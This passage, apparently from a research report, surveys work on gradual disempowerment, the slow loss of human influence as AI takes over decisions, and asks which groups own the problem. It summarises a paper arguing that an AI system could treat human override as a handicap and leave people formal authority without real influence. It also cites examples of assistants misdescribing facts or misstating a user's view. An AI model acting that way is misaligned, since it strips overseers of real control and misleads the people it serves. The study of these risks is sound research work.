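Harm to one person's judgement is different from a society's loss of influence. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could disempower this person by describing the forest as scrubland, pressing its own values on them, or drafting a public comment that misstates their view.

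Now suppose the assistant describes the forest accurately, helps the person work out what they think and writes a comment that expresses it exactly. Ten thousand other people receive equally good help. The planning office cannot read so many comments, so its own AI system summarises them, and officials approve whatever the system recommends. None of these people is situationally disempowered, but their comments may no longer affect what happens to the forest. Conversely, a man can be harmed by sending his former partner a disastrous message that a chatbot wrote, while society has no less control over its future.

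Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what they measured, and say it could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. They do not count a loss of skill as disempowering if people can still understand their situation and act on their values. Someone who can navigate by satellite but not by the stars is not disempowered by this definition. Lost skills matter more for slow failure, because a society that has forgotten how to do a job cannot easily take it back from machines.

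The sample also leaves out much of what matters for slow failure, because it contains consumer chats and the first step removed purely technical ones. In the stories by Christiano and Critch, people lose control mainly because companies and governments hand over ordinary work. A manager who lets AI choose the firm's suppliers has no delusions and will probably be pleased with the result. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and rarely looked disempowering, although it is one of the areas where people are handing over the most work.

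Sharma and colleagues suggest one way individual harm could become social. Before AI systems replace people, teams of people and AI will probably outcompete people who work without AI. If those teams produce work that reflects human values less faithfully, the economy and culture could drift even while people keep their jobs. They cite an experiment that gives the idea some support, in which opinionated writing assistants shifted the views people expressed in their texts. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to compare what the teams and unaided people produce, and find out which group wins customers or readers.

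### Models of lost influence

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026) gives a more specific version of the research that Kulveit and colleagues wanted. Researchers would distinguish AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, find the points beyond which the loss of influence becomes critical, and measure how well different remedies work. The paper adds that researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone.

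Two months later, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposed such a definition for a very simple case, with one person and an AI system that can act only by giving advice. It measures the person's power by what they can still secure, and the AI system's power by how far it can move the world from the course the person would otherwise have taken. A suitable measure of power has to meet four conditions:

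- It uses the person's actual goals, with no need to average over goals they might have had.
- It measures the ability to change outcomes and ignores good luck, so people do not count as more powerful just because their country has become richer.
- It gives the AI system no power if its advice has no effect, and as much power as a system that acts directly if the person always follows its advice.
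- It allows researchers to express disempowerment as a single number, the gap between what the person could originally have attained and what they actually attain.

These conditions help in thinking about slow failure. The condition about luck addresses the problem that rising incomes can hide a loss of influence. The condition about advice covers cases where officials keep the right to decide but approve everything their adviser recommends, because it treats the adviser as the one making the decisions.

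The definition is harder to extend to a whole society, because people often have power only as a group. If a government abolished elections in a country with a million voters, each voter would lose very little individual power, since a single vote almost never decides the result. Adding up these losses would miss most of what the voters had lost together, which is the ability to remove a government.

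*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models institutions, assuming that they lose 8% of their capacity a year through erosion and 9% a year through disuse. It compares how long the loss would take to become irreversible under different reforms, such as making decisions easier to contest. Policymakers would want this kind of comparison, but the rates are very uncertain. At 8% a year, erosion alone would halve an institution's capacity in about eight years. The paper also tests erosion rates from 3% to 15%, which would halve capacity in about 23 years and a little over four years, respectively.

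The evidence for these rates is also hard to apply to governments. The sources for the 8% figure include studies of outsourcing and a finding that people who relied on AI lost 10–15% of a skill each month. At 10% a month, the loss over a year would be about 72%. Individuals' skills may fade much faster than the capacity of institutions, which have records, rules and new recruits. The model is probably more useful for comparing reforms than for predicting dates, and even the comparison depends on the assumed effect of each reform.

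*The Veto Variable* (2026), another theoretical paper, questions whether slow failure requires competition. It treats people's ability to override an AI system as a disadvantage to that system, whatever its goal. It argues that even a system with no rivals that was working for people's welfare could, as a rational strategy, leave them with formal authority but little real influence. If the argument is right, part of slow failure is a problem for ordinary alignment research, because researchers could look for this behaviour in a single model. The argument does not show whether real AI systems would behave this way.

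Simulations make it possible to study many actors at once, as Google DeepMind's researchers and Kilian both suggested. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) warns that the results depend on the institutional rules under which the AI agents interact, as well as on the agents themselves. In a study of slow failure, a researcher could therefore produce or prevent a loss of human influence just by choosing the rules of the simulated market. But a researcher who kept the agents the same and changed only the rules could learn which rules protect people's influence, which is close to the question about incentives that Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted people to ask.

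### Measuring the loss in real societies

Duvenaud described some projects of this kind in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, though he admitted that the research was still in "beta". One was a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much control people are losing over time. Another was to train language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1950, and test how well they predict what happened next. If these models forecast well, researchers could use a current model to predict the effects of different policies.

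Testing a model on past events is a good way to check its forecasts, but history may not include the case that matters most. A model trained on text from before 1950 could perhaps predict how washing machines or computers affected employment. That would not show that a current model can predict what governments would do if they no longer needed workers, because this has never happened.

An index seems more practical, and Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures that it could track. One is "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and students stop investing in human skills that they expect AI to replace. This could show up in training budgets and university applications years before any jobs disappeared. Another is that governments make employers pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but impose few equivalent costs for AI. These measures would show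 that people were becoming less necessary but, as with Kilian's proposed index, researchers would also need evidence about decisions, such as whether public objections still change policy.

### Which of these efforts count as owners

By the three tests for a technical owner, the efforts described here compare as follows:

| Effort | Remit | People | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Cooperation and multi-agent risk | The foundation's researchers and outside contributors | Experiments, simulations and theory |
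| Systemic safety | Risks from the wider system, such as misuse and poor decisions | Two authors writing a guide for other researchers | Risk analysis and machine-learning research |
| Study of Claude conversations | Disempowerment of individual users | Four authors, one of whom did all the experimental analysis | Automated analysis of conversations |
| Disempowerment index and historical language models | Slow failure itself | No team named in Duvenaud's interview | Indicators and forecasts, at an early stage |
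| Theoretical models of 2026 | Particular mechanisms of slow failure | Authors of separate papers | Mathematical models and theoretical arguments |

The Cooperative AI Foundation is the clearest owner of any work in the table. It organised the 2025 report, helped to run a hackathon on multi-agent safety in 2023 and has funded research by at least one of the report's contributors. Someone who agrees with Critch that slow failure is mainly a failure to cooperate could reasonably say that at least its main cause had a technical owner before 2025. But if the main problem is that institutions will no longer need people, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, the foundation works on a related problem rather than the main one.

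Anthropic's involvement in the study of Claude conversations also matters because outside researchers could not have done it without the company's data. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic led the project, and Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who both co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, supervised it. An AI company has therefore supported technical work inspired partly by concern about slow failure, but this was a single study of individual users, not a research programme.

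The ACS research group may be a better candidate. Kulveit belonged to it when the gradual disempowerment paper appeared, and Douglas had joined by the time of the Claude study. The group has people who work on slow failure, but these affiliations alone do not show whether reducing it is part of the group's remit or how many of its staff work on it. A team elsewhere could also be working on the problem without having published.

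The work on slow failure itself therefore looks scattered, although more of it has appeared since 2025. Researchers working separately can still make progress on definitions and models. Sharma and colleagues have also published their prompts so that other companies can repeat the study on their own assistants. Separate groups would find it much harder to produce an index, because someone has to collect the same figures every year for long enough to see a gradual change.
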